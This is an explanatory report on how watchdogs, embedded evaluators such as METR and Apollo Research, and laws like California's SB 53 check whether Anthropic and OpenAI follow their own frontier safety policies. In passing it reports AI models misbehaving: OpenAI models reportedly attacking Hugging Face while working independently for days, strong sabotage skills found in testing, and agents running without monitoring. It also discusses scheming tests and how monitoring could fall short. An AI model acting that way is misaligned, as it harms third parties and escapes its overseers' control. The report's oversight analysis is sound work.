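Anthropic's Risk Reports are due at most six months apart. It published the first in February 2026 and another in August, close to that limit. The next is due by February 2027, so none was overdue at the start of December 2026.

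Anthropic also reported meeting two goals from its Frontier Safety Roadmap by 2 April 2026, about five weeks after the policy that introduced the roadmap took effect. The goals were to launch a set of ambitious security research projects and to write an internal report on how changes to data retention could improve its safeguards. Launching a project is much easier than finishing it, and Anthropic replaced the first goal with more detailed ones. If it misses those, it has to address the failure in its next Risk Report, but it doesn't have to delay any model.

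OpenAI's most important delay concerned the framework itself. The April 2025 version requires OpenAI to review the framework at least once a year and "potentially update" it. On 1 September 2026, more than 16 months later, that version was still in force, and the rewrite that Axios reported in August was unfinished. OpenAI may still have met the annual review requirement, because a private review that changed nothing would satisfy it.

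OpenAI broke no deadline by releasing Astra before finishing the rewrite, but this had worse consequences than Anthropic missing its deadline by three days. OpenAI had to apply an unclear halt clause to the first model that might have triggered it.

None of these lapses is known to have held up a model. The delays to training in 2026 came from gates that OpenAI introduced that summer, which held work until someone had completed a required step. Immediately after the Hugging Face incident, OpenAI stopped running frontier models in its research clusters on work that could execute code or use tools with internet access. It restored a more limited and secure way to run code fairly quickly, then checked each workload before letting it resume. Many Astra workloads later had to wait until staff had moved them to more secure systems. Nobody had missed a deadline in either case.

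Anthropic could give its Risk Reports the same force by not releasing significantly more capable models while a report is overdue. But a dispute over one paragraph could then hold up a model that nobody considers dangerous. Executives might also rush a report to protect a launch date, the problem that led Anthropic to lengthen its testing interval in 2024.

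## How outside reviewers judge adherence

Anthropic's three-day lapse in 2024 is public because Anthropic disclosed it. Outsiders can judge a developer without relying on such disclosures by scoring the text of its policy, comparing its public conduct with its promises, or getting permission to look inside the company. A score for the text shows how much the policy requires, which matters because a developer can follow a weak policy perfectly. It can't show *adherence*, which is whether the developer did what its own policy says.

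### Scoring the text

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) grades nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, including the quality of their published safety frameworks. In that area, graders consider how systematically a company looks for risks, whether it has measurable thresholds that trigger specific responses, how thorough its safeguards are, and who is responsible for managing risk.

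A panel of seven experts awards letter grades, which the institute averages on a scale from 0 (F) to 4.3 (A+). Each expert decides how much weight to give each indicator, and some do not grade every area.

| Developer | Grade for safety framework | Overall grade | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | B- | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| Meta | C- | D+ | 1.32 |
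| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |

The other four companies, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud, DeepSeek and Mistral, got a D- or an F for their frameworks, and the institute urged each to publish a full one.

Readers can learn little about a company's policy from its overall grade, because the framework counts for only a sixth of that grade. If Anthropic had received an F for its framework, its overall score would have fallen to about 2.2, which is still a C. A small difference in score can also change the letter grade. OpenAI has dropped from a C+ to a C since the previous index, but its score is only 0.02 below the cutoff for a C+.

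The index's strongest criticism is that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or dropped pledges to pause on their own as danger approaches, and that some now make a pause depend on competitors. Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) took this as a sign that the voluntary system was eroding before governments had built a durable replacement.

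The institute also looked at who could stop a release. It wants OpenAI to remove its leaders' power to override the Safety Advisory Group. It couldn't tell which body at Google DeepMind could halt a deployment independently of the executives, and it found no procedure at xAI that links a crossed threshold to a deployment decision.

The index is less useful for judging how companies handle inconclusive results. In the institute's summary, none of the four framework indicators specifically covers what a company does when it can't tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. The institute instead urges companies to replace qualitative thresholds with quantitative ones.

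Numbers would make a policy easier to check, but they don't help much if the test is poor. A developer could classify Heron, the invented model from earlier, as dangerous if it scores above 80% on a virology test. That threshold is measurable and triggers a specific response, but a high score still wouldn't show how dangerous Heron is. Anthropic's old precautionary default handled this problem better without a number.

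The graders also depend on what companies reveal. The Future of Life Institute can't verify companies' claims, so it has to assume their official reports are truthful. It acknowledges that poor transparency is hard to tell apart from poor practice. The five companies that answered its survey took the top five places overall. They may well be safer, but they also gave the graders more information.

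SaferAI, an AI risk management nonprofit, publishes its own ratings of the same policies. It also developed the indicators that the institute uses for frameworks and shared its evidence, so similar verdicts from the two organisations wouldn't be independent confirmation. Longterm Wiki's *Responsible Scaling Policies* page reports SaferAI grades of 1.9 to 2.2 out of 5 for how specific the major policies are. Those grades predate Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite. The narrow range suggests that SaferAI found the older policies about equally vague.

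### A study that found no guarantees

*The 2025 OpenAI Preparedness Framework does not guarantee any AI risk mitigation* (2025) sorts the provisions of OpenAI's framework by whether they demand, request, encourage or allow something, rather than grading the framework.

The study finds that the framework requests tests for a small minority of AI risks and requires none. It also doesn't guarantee the money, independence or time that testing would need. It allows the chief executive to deploy very dangerous capabilities unilaterally, especially if other developers do so, and it requests but doesn't require oversight by a board committee. The study concludes that the framework doesn't guarantee any practice that would reduce risk.

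On an ordinary reading, this conclusion is too harsh. OpenAI's framework requires staff to run automated tests on covered models before release and prohibits releasing a High model without sufficient safeguards. The conclusion makes more sense if a requirement counts as a guarantee only when someone outside the company's leadership can enforce it. The study suggests this standard when it calls the framework "materially nothing more than a PDF file".

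Almost any voluntary policy would fail by that standard, including Anthropic's old one, which had a much stronger default for uncertain cases. The method is good for finding loopholes but poor at distinguishing a policy with one narrow exception from one that consists entirely of exceptions.

One of the study's examples is also weak. The study criticises OpenAI for encouraging the release of models with "Medium" capabilities and cites o1, which OpenAI had graded Medium for persuasion. But OpenAI released o1 under its 2023 framework, and the 2025 version has neither a Medium grade nor a persuasion category.

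Reading a policy's text also doesn't reveal whether a company will do more than the policy requires. No one could have predicted from OpenAI's 2025 framework alone that the company would slow its work on Astra before confirming that the model was Critical.

### Comparing promises with conduct

A watchdog starts with a promise whose date or condition outsiders can check. It then finds the version of the policy in force at the time and looks for public evidence of what the company did. The Midas Project did this when it accused OpenAI of breaking the law over GPT-5.3-Codex. It compared the wording on internal safeguards in OpenAI's framework with the company's admission in the system card that its monitoring fell short. Outsiders could not have made that comparison without the admission.

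OpenAI's promise about outside evaluators shows how the method works and why it often doesn't produce a clear verdict. On 12 September 2026, Sam Altman pledged that independent evaluators would get "employee-like access" to the company's systems. On 16 November, OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the agreements with the pledge and concluded that they didn't meet it.

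Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, is one of the four organisations assessing OpenAI. It says in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access is "not comparable" to an employee's. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, pointed out in NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that no assessor could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Only two of the four seemed to be allowed to talk to employees.

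It is harder to say whether OpenAI *broke* the pledge. Neither Mowshowitz nor NPR mentions a deadline for it, and OpenAI told NPR that it expected to deepen the relationships over time. OpenAI also said the agreements fulfilled a different commitment, under an accord with the White House, and Mowshowitz finds that claim plausible. The verdict depends partly on which commitment the reviewer checks, because a company can keep one and fall short of another on the same subject.

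Commentators also tend to mix broken promises with decisions they simply dislike. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces nine complaints about Anthropic by Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. They include the company's move away from unilateral commitments to stop, and a separate "frontier compliance framework" that, according to Calvin, puts no binding limits on internal use. They also include deals for $500 billion of computing power and an in-house chip team.

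Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, replied that the chip team, the computing deals and two similar items were ordinary business. He accepted that Anthropic could have handled three others better, and defended the two policy changes as necessary for flexibility. He also listed sacrifices the company had made for safety, such as strict biology filters and the delay of its Mythos model. Both lists are relevant to whether people should trust Anthropic, but neither shows whether the company followed its policy, and changing a rule before acting doesn't break it.

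This work also depends on a few people continuing it. AI Lab Watch and a related site on companies' safety claims are both projects of one researcher, Zach Stein-Perlman. According to the Future of Life Institute, he last updated them in September 2025, so they do not cover Anthropic's rewrite or OpenAI's first Critical model.

Even a well-funded watchdog would miss decisions that leave no public record, such as a private finding about one of Anthropic's internal models or a decision by OpenAI's leaders to overrule the Safety Advisory Group. A reviewer needs access to internal records to check these.

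### What reviewers see from inside

Apollo Research had three days to test Astra before its release. Later that month, it argued for closer access in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). It argued that testers who see only the finished model arrive too late to catch problems like the Hugging Face attack, which arose much earlier in development, and that they can't see whether a company monitors all its internal uses of a model or how it responds to alarming behaviour.

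METR has reviewed Anthropic's work several times, with very different levels of access. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts with and without redactions, so METR could see what would be withheld from the public. For Claude Mythos 5.1, in September 2026, METR (2026) had ten business days with the model, scores on 212 benchmarks, a questionnaire and an interview with one staff member. METR drafted the summary for the system card, and Anthropic could edit it before METR signed off.

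A review can also change the document under review. METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) accounts for changes that METR expected Anthropic to make to its February Risk Report. METR also published a version that judges the report as it stood on 27 April, with an appendix explaining the differences. Readers with only the updated review would have seen a milder assessment and could not have told what Anthropic's original argument lacked.

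### Accepting the conclusion but not the argument

In October 2026, METR agreed with one of the main conclusions in Anthropic's August Risk Report, that the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models was low, but rejected much of the argument for it. Anthropic had based this conclusion on the claims that the models were unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards were at least somewhat likely to prevent a catastrophe if the models were misaligned.

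In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as a best guess that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They gave much less credit to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

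These positions are consistent. An inspector might agree that a bridge is safe because only cyclists use it, and still reject the engineer's calculations for lorries.

A hypothetical example shows why the difference matters. Suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is misaligned, is capable of causing one, and gets past the safeguards. The company puts the three chances at 2%, 1% and 20%, and the reviewer puts them at 30%, 1% and 50%. Multiplying the chances gives a risk of 0.004% by the company's estimates and 0.15% by the reviewer's. Both might call their result low. If the next model has a 50% chance of being capable enough, the company's estimate rises to 0.2% and the reviewer's to 7.5%.

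Agreement that rests on models' weak capabilities therefore gets weaker as models improve. The October review covered Anthropic's models as of July, and the company has since released stronger ones.

Jurkovic and colleagues call their review "relatively lightweight", and they worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or redacted any part of the review. It redacted nothing, and METR changed none of its conclusions while Anthropic reviewed the text. Anthropic deserves credit for letting such a critical review appear, but readers can't know whether it would do so every time.

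### A threshold that models may already have crossed

METR got much more access for its next review. On 15 October, Anthropic announced that six METR staff could use its internal tools and systems almost as freely as its own risk assessment team. The company also gave them hardware and office space, and it cannot veto the risk analyses they publish, according to 春夏冬's *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (2026).

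METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) followed three weeks later. METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but considered it "plausible" that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated AI research.

METR's review is outside evidence on the hardest kind of case, where nobody can tell whether a model has crossed a threshold. Under its 2025 default, Anthropic would have struggled to justify the lower classification if a well-informed reviewer thought the model had plausibly crossed the threshold, but under version 3.4, METR's view doesn't trigger anything by itself. Anthropic found later in November that it had met the threshold, but the timing doesn't show that METR's review influenced that decision.

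Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning either. In a companion report, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could freely share its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions were meant to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible, since a detailed account of how to accelerate AI research could increase the danger. METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss.

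When the evidence is secret, readers have to trust the reviewer. In *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, Gyges (2026) argues that they shouldn't trust METR, because it would fail the independence rules for accountants, it has too few staff for the job, and Anthropic can revoke any authority it has. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it works from a research centre that also hosts some of those employees.

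The points about ties and authority are fair. But METR's conclusions don't look like a captured reviewer's, since it criticised Anthropic's main safety argument within weeks of Gyges's post. The weak authority is probably the bigger problem, because METR can tell the public that a threshold may have been crossed but can't make Anthropic act.

### The terms at OpenAI

OpenAI's four assessors have narrower tasks than METR has at Anthropic.

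| Assessor | What it examines | Main limits |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to subvert their controls, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; OpenAI can request redactions |
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, with a test of its monitoring to follow | The first phase covers only that run |
| Transluce | The quality of OpenAI's internal alignment tests | Six weeks; no published results about models that only OpenAI uses |
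| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly serves OpenAI's own researchers |

Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model but can publish results only about released ones. If it found that an unreleased model was deceiving testers, the public wouldn't learn this from its report. The unredacted findings would go to the Safety and Security Committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which could at least question the executives.

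Conversations with staff are also restricted. OpenAI keeps a list of employees whom Apollo's team can talk to freely. If anyone else approaches them, Apollo's team must involve OpenAI before talking substantively, NPR reported. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently, according to terms that Mowshowitz quotes. These restrictions would probably discourage an employee who wanted to report that executives had ignored a warning.

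The terms also protect the assessors in some ways. OpenAI can't ask Apollo to remove a finding just because it is unfavourable. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal and explain how it limits the conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls these "meta-transparency" rights and describes them as essential. Transluce isn't taking payment and will report which access requests OpenAI approved or declined. But OpenAI can ask assessors to delay publication, which gives it time to fix a security hole but could also keep a finding private until after a launch.

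These pilots fall short of what outside researchers recommend. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, a September 2026 paper from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, calls for continuous assessments with detailed reports at least once a quarter and a clear way to escalate concerns. A six-week visit covers less than an eighth of a year. Reviewers can learn about some of the remaining time from older records, and Transluce will get transcripts of earlier training and test runs, but OpenAI decides which records reviewers see.

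### Who checks the procedures?

Most of these reviewers assess danger rather than adherence to safety policies. Amodei's announcement of Anthropic's plan for embedded evaluators, quoted by Gyges, said their role would include verifying "adherence to safety practices and commitments". But METR's October and November reviews mainly assess whether Anthropic's models are dangerous and whether its arguments are sound. The four assessors at OpenAI will study models, training and monitoring. An assessor could conclude that a training run was safe without finding out whether the Safety Advisory Group had received the reports it was due.

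Anthropic's roughly annual compliance review comes closest to an audit of adherence. The outside reviewer has access to the records, so it could find lapses that watchdogs wouldn't hear about, such as a missing signature on a Risk Report. The public might not learn of them unless Anthropic chose to publish the result.

The compliance review also leaves out the most important judgments. A reviewer can confirm that the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer approved an assessment of Heron without considering whether the assessment was any good. METR's October review instead evaluated the argument and found it inadequate, but that criticism doesn't imply that anyone at Anthropic had skipped a step.

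### Why verdicts on the same company differ

Anthropic came first in the Future of Life Institute's index, which praised its "solid" tests for scheming and misalignment. A few months later, METR found that Anthropic's August report was far from good enough to rule misalignment out. The findings differ partly because the index only used evidence up to 3 June. The two reviews also applied different standards, and solid tests can earn a good grade while leaving too much uncertainty for a confident conclusion.

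Reviewers' judgments also depend on what evidence they can see. In the confidential version of the report, Jurkovic and colleagues saw examples that made them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Scoring public documents, however carefully, could not have revealed this. This also suggests that grades based on public evidence may be too generous, at least on monitoring, but it is only one case.

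Verdicts on OpenAI's framework differ for another reason. The institute gave it a C+, while the 2025 study found that it guaranteed nothing. The institute gives partial credit for having tests, safeguards and an advisory group, but under the study's standard, these earn no credit if the chief executive can override them. The institute's grade is more useful for comparing OpenAI with Mistral, and the study is more useful for judging whether the policy would stop a determined chief executive.

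A developer can exploit these differences by quoting whichever verdict suits it. For example, "METR agrees that risk is low" would mislead readers about the October review as a whole, because it accurately summarizes only one sentence.

### Following a flexible policy

A company finds it much easier to follow a policy that leaves most decisions to its own judgment. A critic commenting on the LessWrong post *Anthropic's updated Responsible Scaling Policy* called Anthropic's October 2024 version "almost maximally flexible" because it no longer specified the tests, safeguards or responses in advance. Sixteen months later, Mowshowitz judged in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that flexibility was the fundamental design principle of the 2026 rewrite.

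Suppose two developers have the same model, Heron. One promises not to release it if it scores above 60% on a certain test. The other promises that its executives will consider all the evidence and decide whether the risk is acceptable. Heron scores 75%, and both developers release it. The first has broken its policy, but the second has followed its own as long as its executives read and signed the report, even though the model and the danger are the same.

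Outsiders therefore learn very little about how careful a developer is from its good adherence to the second, flexible policy. Suppose, using invented percentages, that half of all developers are careful, and that 99% of careful developers and 95% of careless ones would comply with the flexible policy. Learning that a developer complied raises the chance that it is careful from 50% to only 51%. If 90% of careful developers and 30% of careless ones would comply with the strict policy, learning that a developer complied with it raises the chance to 75%. Compliance with a rule that nearly every developer can follow is always weak evidence that a developer is careful.

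A strict policy produces more recorded violations, including harmless ones such as Anthropic's late tests in 2024. Ranking developers by number of violations would reward those that promise the least, and a company could improve its record just by loosening its rules.

Strict rules aren't always better. Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to keep commitments it won't follow. They also value Anthropic's Risk Reports for making the company more transparent, although the reports still rely largely on what Anthropic says about itself. But they worry that other developers will use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments without adding anything in return.

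Procedural rules are most valuable when they produce something that outsiders can criticise. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* lists the problems covered in Anthropic's August report, including a case in which AI agents with access to sensitive resources ran without monitoring or restrictions. Anthropic's policy required it to publish a Risk Report but not to prove that its models were safe. Because Anthropic followed that rule, METR could examine its argument and explain why the argument wasn't good enough.

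## What the law adds when a developer departs from its own policy

Outside reviewers can't make a developer act on their findings, but a government can at least impose a fine. Since January 2026, California has required the largest AI developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, so a company that breaks its own framework may also break the law. But most of what the law requires depends on what the company wrote, and the law has no rule of its own for uncertain or late decisions if the framework leaves them out.

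### What California requires

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (SB 53, 2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Its main duties apply to developers that train such models and have annual revenue above $500 million. Each must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. Catastrophic risk means a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in property damage.

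The framework must describe how the developer approaches ten subjects, including setting capability thresholds, applying safeguards based on test results, and reviewing both before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company. The developer chooses the thresholds and safeguards and can change them, as long as it publishes any material change, with its reasons, within 30 days.

The law also requires reports. The developer must publish a summary of its risk assessments and their results by the day it releases a model. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule it sets, it must send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. It has 15 days to report a "critical safety incident", or 24 hours if someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury.

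A developer that doesn't follow its framework or publish the required documents faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity. Only California's Attorney General can sue for the penalty. A State Assembly committee analysis lists late amendments that cut the maximum from $10 million and made the assessments of internal use confidential.

SB 53 gives nobody the power to order a developer to withdraw a model or stop training one. If holding back Heron, the invented model from earlier, would cost its developer $50 million, a $1 million fine would do little to deter the developer from releasing it. Bad publicity and the cost of a lawsuit might be stronger deterrents.

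### When a finding is uncertain or late

SB 53 requires a developer to act on uncertainty about a model's risk only if the developer's own framework does. Suppose Heron's developer has promised to treat a model as dangerous whenever it can't rule out that the model has crossed a threshold. If it releases Heron with ordinary safeguards after an inconclusive test, it breaks its framework and therefore the law. If it has promised stronger safeguards only after *finding* that a model has crossed the threshold, the same release is lawful. If it has promised "appropriate" safeguards, the Attorney General would have to persuade a court that the ones it used were inappropriate.

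Uncertainty about how dangerous a model is would probably help the developer in court, because the side that sues ordinarily has to prove its case. California's SB 53 does shift the burden of proof in cases of retaliation against whistleblowers. Once an employee shows that protected whistleblowing contributed to a punishment, the developer must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action anyway. SB 53 has no similar rule for a developer that releases a model without knowing how dangerous it is.

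Similarly, putting off an assessment is a violation only if the developer's own framework required it by a certain time. The summary due at release covers the assessments the developer made under that framework, and the developer can honestly report that the results were inconclusive. The regular summary for the state covers "any assessment" of internal use, so a developer that keeps putting off an assessment has nothing to send.

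The law makes hidden lapses easier to discover. Employees responsible for managing the risk of critical incidents can report violations to the Attorney General, and developers may not punish them for it. Such an employee could use this protection to report that OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group had never received a required report, but a contractor couldn't. Developers must also keep unredacted versions of their published documents for five years.

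### Europe, New York and Illinois

The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI seems to put more of the burden on the developer, judging by OpenAI's description of its compliance in the Frontier Governance Framework. Under this framework, OpenAI can approve a model for release or further development if the remaining risk is acceptable after allowing for safety margins. If the risk is too high, OpenAI doesn't release the model until it has added enough safeguards.

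Under this wording, a developer should go ahead only if it finds the risk acceptable, so uncertainty counts against the developer to some extent. But OpenAI sets its own safety margins, so it could still find the risk acceptable despite serious doubts.

OpenAI reviews the reports on its most capable models every six months, but it doesn't have to update a report if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if the model is similarly safe or safer, or if it plans to release a more capable model within a month. A company that releases models often could use the last exception repeatedly. If OpenAI has reason to think that its grounds for accepting a risk no longer hold, it updates the report after completing a new risk assessment, but it sets no deadline for that assessment. When it finds that it hasn't followed the code, it draws up a plan to fix the problem.

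New York (with its RAISE Act) and Illinois have also passed frontier AI laws. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) describes the laws in all three states as built around transparency, safety frameworks and incident reporting. It calls mandatory transparency the right starting point because AI changes too quickly for detailed rules. Transparency can reveal an uncertain finding, but the developer doesn't have to add safeguards unless the law or its own framework requires them in that situation.

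### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

The Midas Project accused OpenAI of violating SB 53 less than six weeks after the law took effect. As Nolan (2026) reported in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*, the group alleged that OpenAI had treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity but left out safeguards against misalignment that its Preparedness Framework required for such models. These safeguards were meant to stop a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work.

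OpenAI stood by the reading in its system card. It said that its policy's wording was ambiguous, but that the policy required those safeguards only if a model rated High also had *long-range autonomy*, the ability to work independently over long periods. OpenAI believed GPT-5.3-Codex lacked this ability and said it was confident that it had complied with the law.

The disputed clause is in a table in OpenAI's 2025 framework. For models with High cybersecurity capability, the safeguards column calls for protection against misalignment "for large-scale internal deployment" and doesn't mention autonomy. In the neighbouring column, which describes the risks, OpenAI warns that a model that could get around its technical controls might, "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, undermine the company's ability to manage every other risk.

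The plain wording favours the Midas Project, since the condition OpenAI relied on isn't in the column that lists what OpenAI must do. But OpenAI can reasonably argue that the clause's purpose supports its reading. The column is headed "Risk-specific safeguard guidelines", and under the framework, staff are meant to identify how a harm could plausibly happen and then choose safeguards that address it. If the harm requires a model that can act alone for a long time, safeguards for a model that can't would achieve little.

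The framework weakens that argument elsewhere by listing "Lack of Autonomous Capability" among the claims OpenAI can use to show that it is protected against a misaligned model. OpenAI would have little reason to include this claim if it never had to make that case for models without autonomy. The claim makes more sense if OpenAI has to make a case for every High model in large-scale internal use, and can argue that the model lacks autonomy as part of that case. This isn't conclusive, because the list isn't limited to cybersecurity.

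A third passage is open to dispute. The framework's entry on long-range autonomy calls for a report on misalignment safeguards if a model is High or Critical in *any* area. Read literally, this covered GPT-5.3-Codex. But OpenAI could answer that the entry concerns only models with long-range autonomy, and the framework calls the report a "potential response".

The Midas Project's reading is therefore the stronger one, though OpenAI's isn't absurd. The Midas Project's reading puts the burden of proof on OpenAI, which had to show in a safeguards report that the model lacked autonomy or was otherwise safe to use. Under OpenAI's reading, the company could skip the report because it had seen no evidence of autonomy.

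### Did the model lack autonomy?

OpenAI's defence also depends on GPT-5.3-Codex lacking long-range autonomy, which OpenAI couldn't establish. The framework defines long-range autonomy as the ability to carry out a long series of actions without human direction, enough for a serious threat such as a cyberattack. One of the two ways a model can reach High in cybersecurity is by automating attacks from start to finish against reasonably well-defended targets. These descriptions overlap a great deal. OpenAI couldn't rule out that the model could automate such attacks, so it is hard to see how the company could be confident that the model lacked the autonomy to carry one out.

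OpenAI could point to two differences. A model can also be High because it finds and exploits software flaws automatically, which may not require long-range autonomy. And the definition of autonomy includes deceiving people when an attack requires it, which not every automated attack does.

The evidence in OpenAI's system card was mixed. In one simulated attack, the model coordinated its work over an unreliable connection, which no earlier model had done reliably. OpenAI wrote that the simulations suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation saw the model keep making progress on difficult tasks after tens of hours. Apollo Research found such strong sabotage skills that it warned against relying too heavily on arguments that a model is incapable of harm, which was the kind of argument OpenAI was making.

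None of this proves long-range autonomy. GPT-5.3-Codex failed the hardest simulations, and Apollo had told it to commit sabotage in short tasks that didn't test whether it could avoid detection. But OpenAI was relying on a lack of evidence of autonomy, even though it had no robust way to test for it. The Midas Project made a similar objection, pointing out that OpenAI's previous, less advanced model had already topped benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously.

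The group also argued that OpenAI should have clarified an unclear clause before the release. OpenAI could easily have done so, because SB 53 allowed it to narrow the clause before launch and publish the new version with its reasons up to 30 days later. Instead, it explained in the system card what it had meant. Nathan Calvin, whose organisation Encode co-sponsored SB 53, objected that the documents didn't look ambiguous to him.

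If the safeguards were required, an honest misreading wouldn't excuse OpenAI for leaving them out. SB 53's good-faith exception covers only statements, and only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances. The exception might protect OpenAI's claim that it had complied, but the company could still be liable for not following its framework.

No court has tested this argument, as far as the public record shows. The Attorney General's office told Nolan that it was committed to enforcing the law but wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. In July, Nolan (2026) returned to the dispute in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has...*, which mentions no action by the state.

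By then, OpenAI's models had attacked Hugging Face, reportedly working independently for days. OpenAI already treated one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol, as High in cybersecurity. Tyler Johnston, the Midas Project's founder, argued that the model behind the attack clearly had long-range autonomy, so the safeguards should have been in place even on OpenAI's reading. This is a good argument about the July models, but it doesn't show what the older GPT-5.3-Codex could do.

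### Are vague promises safer?

A flexible policy is already easier to follow than a specific one. If a law only requires a company to follow its own policy, the company has another reason to word that policy more vaguely. A lawyer asked to reduce the risk of a lawsuit would recommend promising "appropriate" monitoring of a model instead of real-time monitoring.

The law could also discourage companies from speaking frankly. A commenter on the LessWrong post *What SB 53, California's new AI law, does* argued that penalties for misleading statements give companies a reason to avoid talking about catastrophic risk. The good-faith exception should reduce this problem, and companies still have to publish summaries of their risk assessments, but they can say less in interviews and blog posts.

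OpenAI's Frontier Governance Framework, published in May 2026, looks like what this incentive would produce. It is now OpenAI's official framework under SB 53, while the Preparedness Framework covers practices that may go beyond legal requirements.

| Subject | Preparedness Framework (April 2025) | Frontier Governance Framework (May 2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Safeguards for a model at the second-highest cybersecurity level | Security controls, protection against misuse and, for large-scale internal use, protection against misalignment | "Appropriate" measures that reduce the risk to an acceptable level |
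| Development of a model at the highest level | Halts until OpenAI has specified sufficient safeguards | Can continue if the remaining risk is acceptable |
| Size of harm covered | Thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage | Includes incidents with more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in damage |
| Main areas covered | Biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, AI self-improvement | Also nuclear and radiological weapons, harmful manipulation and wider loss of control |

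Both documents define the second-highest cybersecurity level in nearly the same way, but the newer one omits the requirement central to the GPT-5.3-Codex dispute. A similar complaint about a later model would therefore be harder to bring under SB 53. This may also explain why Nolan called OpenAI's safety commitments legally binding in February and the Preparedness Framework voluntary in July.

The newer document covers smaller disasters and more kinds of danger than the older one, and it requires OpenAI to justify in writing any risk it accepts. It is less specific mainly about what OpenAI must do when a model becomes dangerous.

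OpenAI said it wrote the new document to explain how its practices fit emerging legal requirements. According to that document, the Preparedness Framework may define catastrophic risk differently and doesn't depend on the amounts of computing power specified in laws. These are sensible reasons to keep two documents. A company might also be less willing to try strict new rules if the state could fine it for every violation. But this arrangement leaves some of OpenAI's most specific promises in the Preparedness Framework, which has less legal force.

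Anthropic separated its legal and voluntary documents earlier, in December 2025, when it announced that a new Frontier Compliance Framework would satisfy SB 53 and that the Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary. It wanted the voluntary policy to reflect what it considered best practice, even where this differed from the law. In the policy, Anthropic says it wants to focus on its most important measures instead of covering every legal obligation.

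SB 53's limits are in tension with Anthropic's case for the law. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it approved of making companies accountable for the commitments in their frameworks, and gave its Responsible Scaling Policy as an example of the practices the law would formalise. In December, it argued that the law would stop companies from quietly abandoning such practices. Two months later, it openly dropped its commitment to pause. SB 53's rules for changing a framework didn't apply because the commitment was in the voluntary policy. Even if they had applied, Anthropic would only have needed to publish the change and its reasons.

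Both companies' choices fit the worry about vague wording, but they don't show that fear of liability caused them. Neither company gave that reason, and Anthropic made the split before SB 53 took effect and before anyone had accused OpenAI of breaking it. A company subject to several laws with different definitions might want a separate compliance document anyway.

The law also partly covers voluntary policies. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk, whichever document they appear in. The Attorney General could therefore sue OpenAI for knowingly making a false claim that it had followed the Preparedness Framework, but might have no grounds to sue if OpenAI broke the framework and admitted it.

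### The California law's first year

California could reduce the advantage of vague wording by demanding more detail. In *Trust but Verify*, a study for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, Singer and colleagues (2026) list the level of detail in frameworks among the choices the state makes in implementing SB 53. They see the law as a way to gather evidence for later policies. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence behind them, and government bodies check what the companies say.

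It isn't clear who would demand the extra detail. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, legislators removed the Attorney General's power to make rules under the law. Instead, the state's Department of Technology makes recommendations to the Legislature, but only on how the law defines the models and developers it covers. The Attorney General could still argue in court that a very vague framework doesn't meet the law's requirements, but otherwise the Legislature would have to act.

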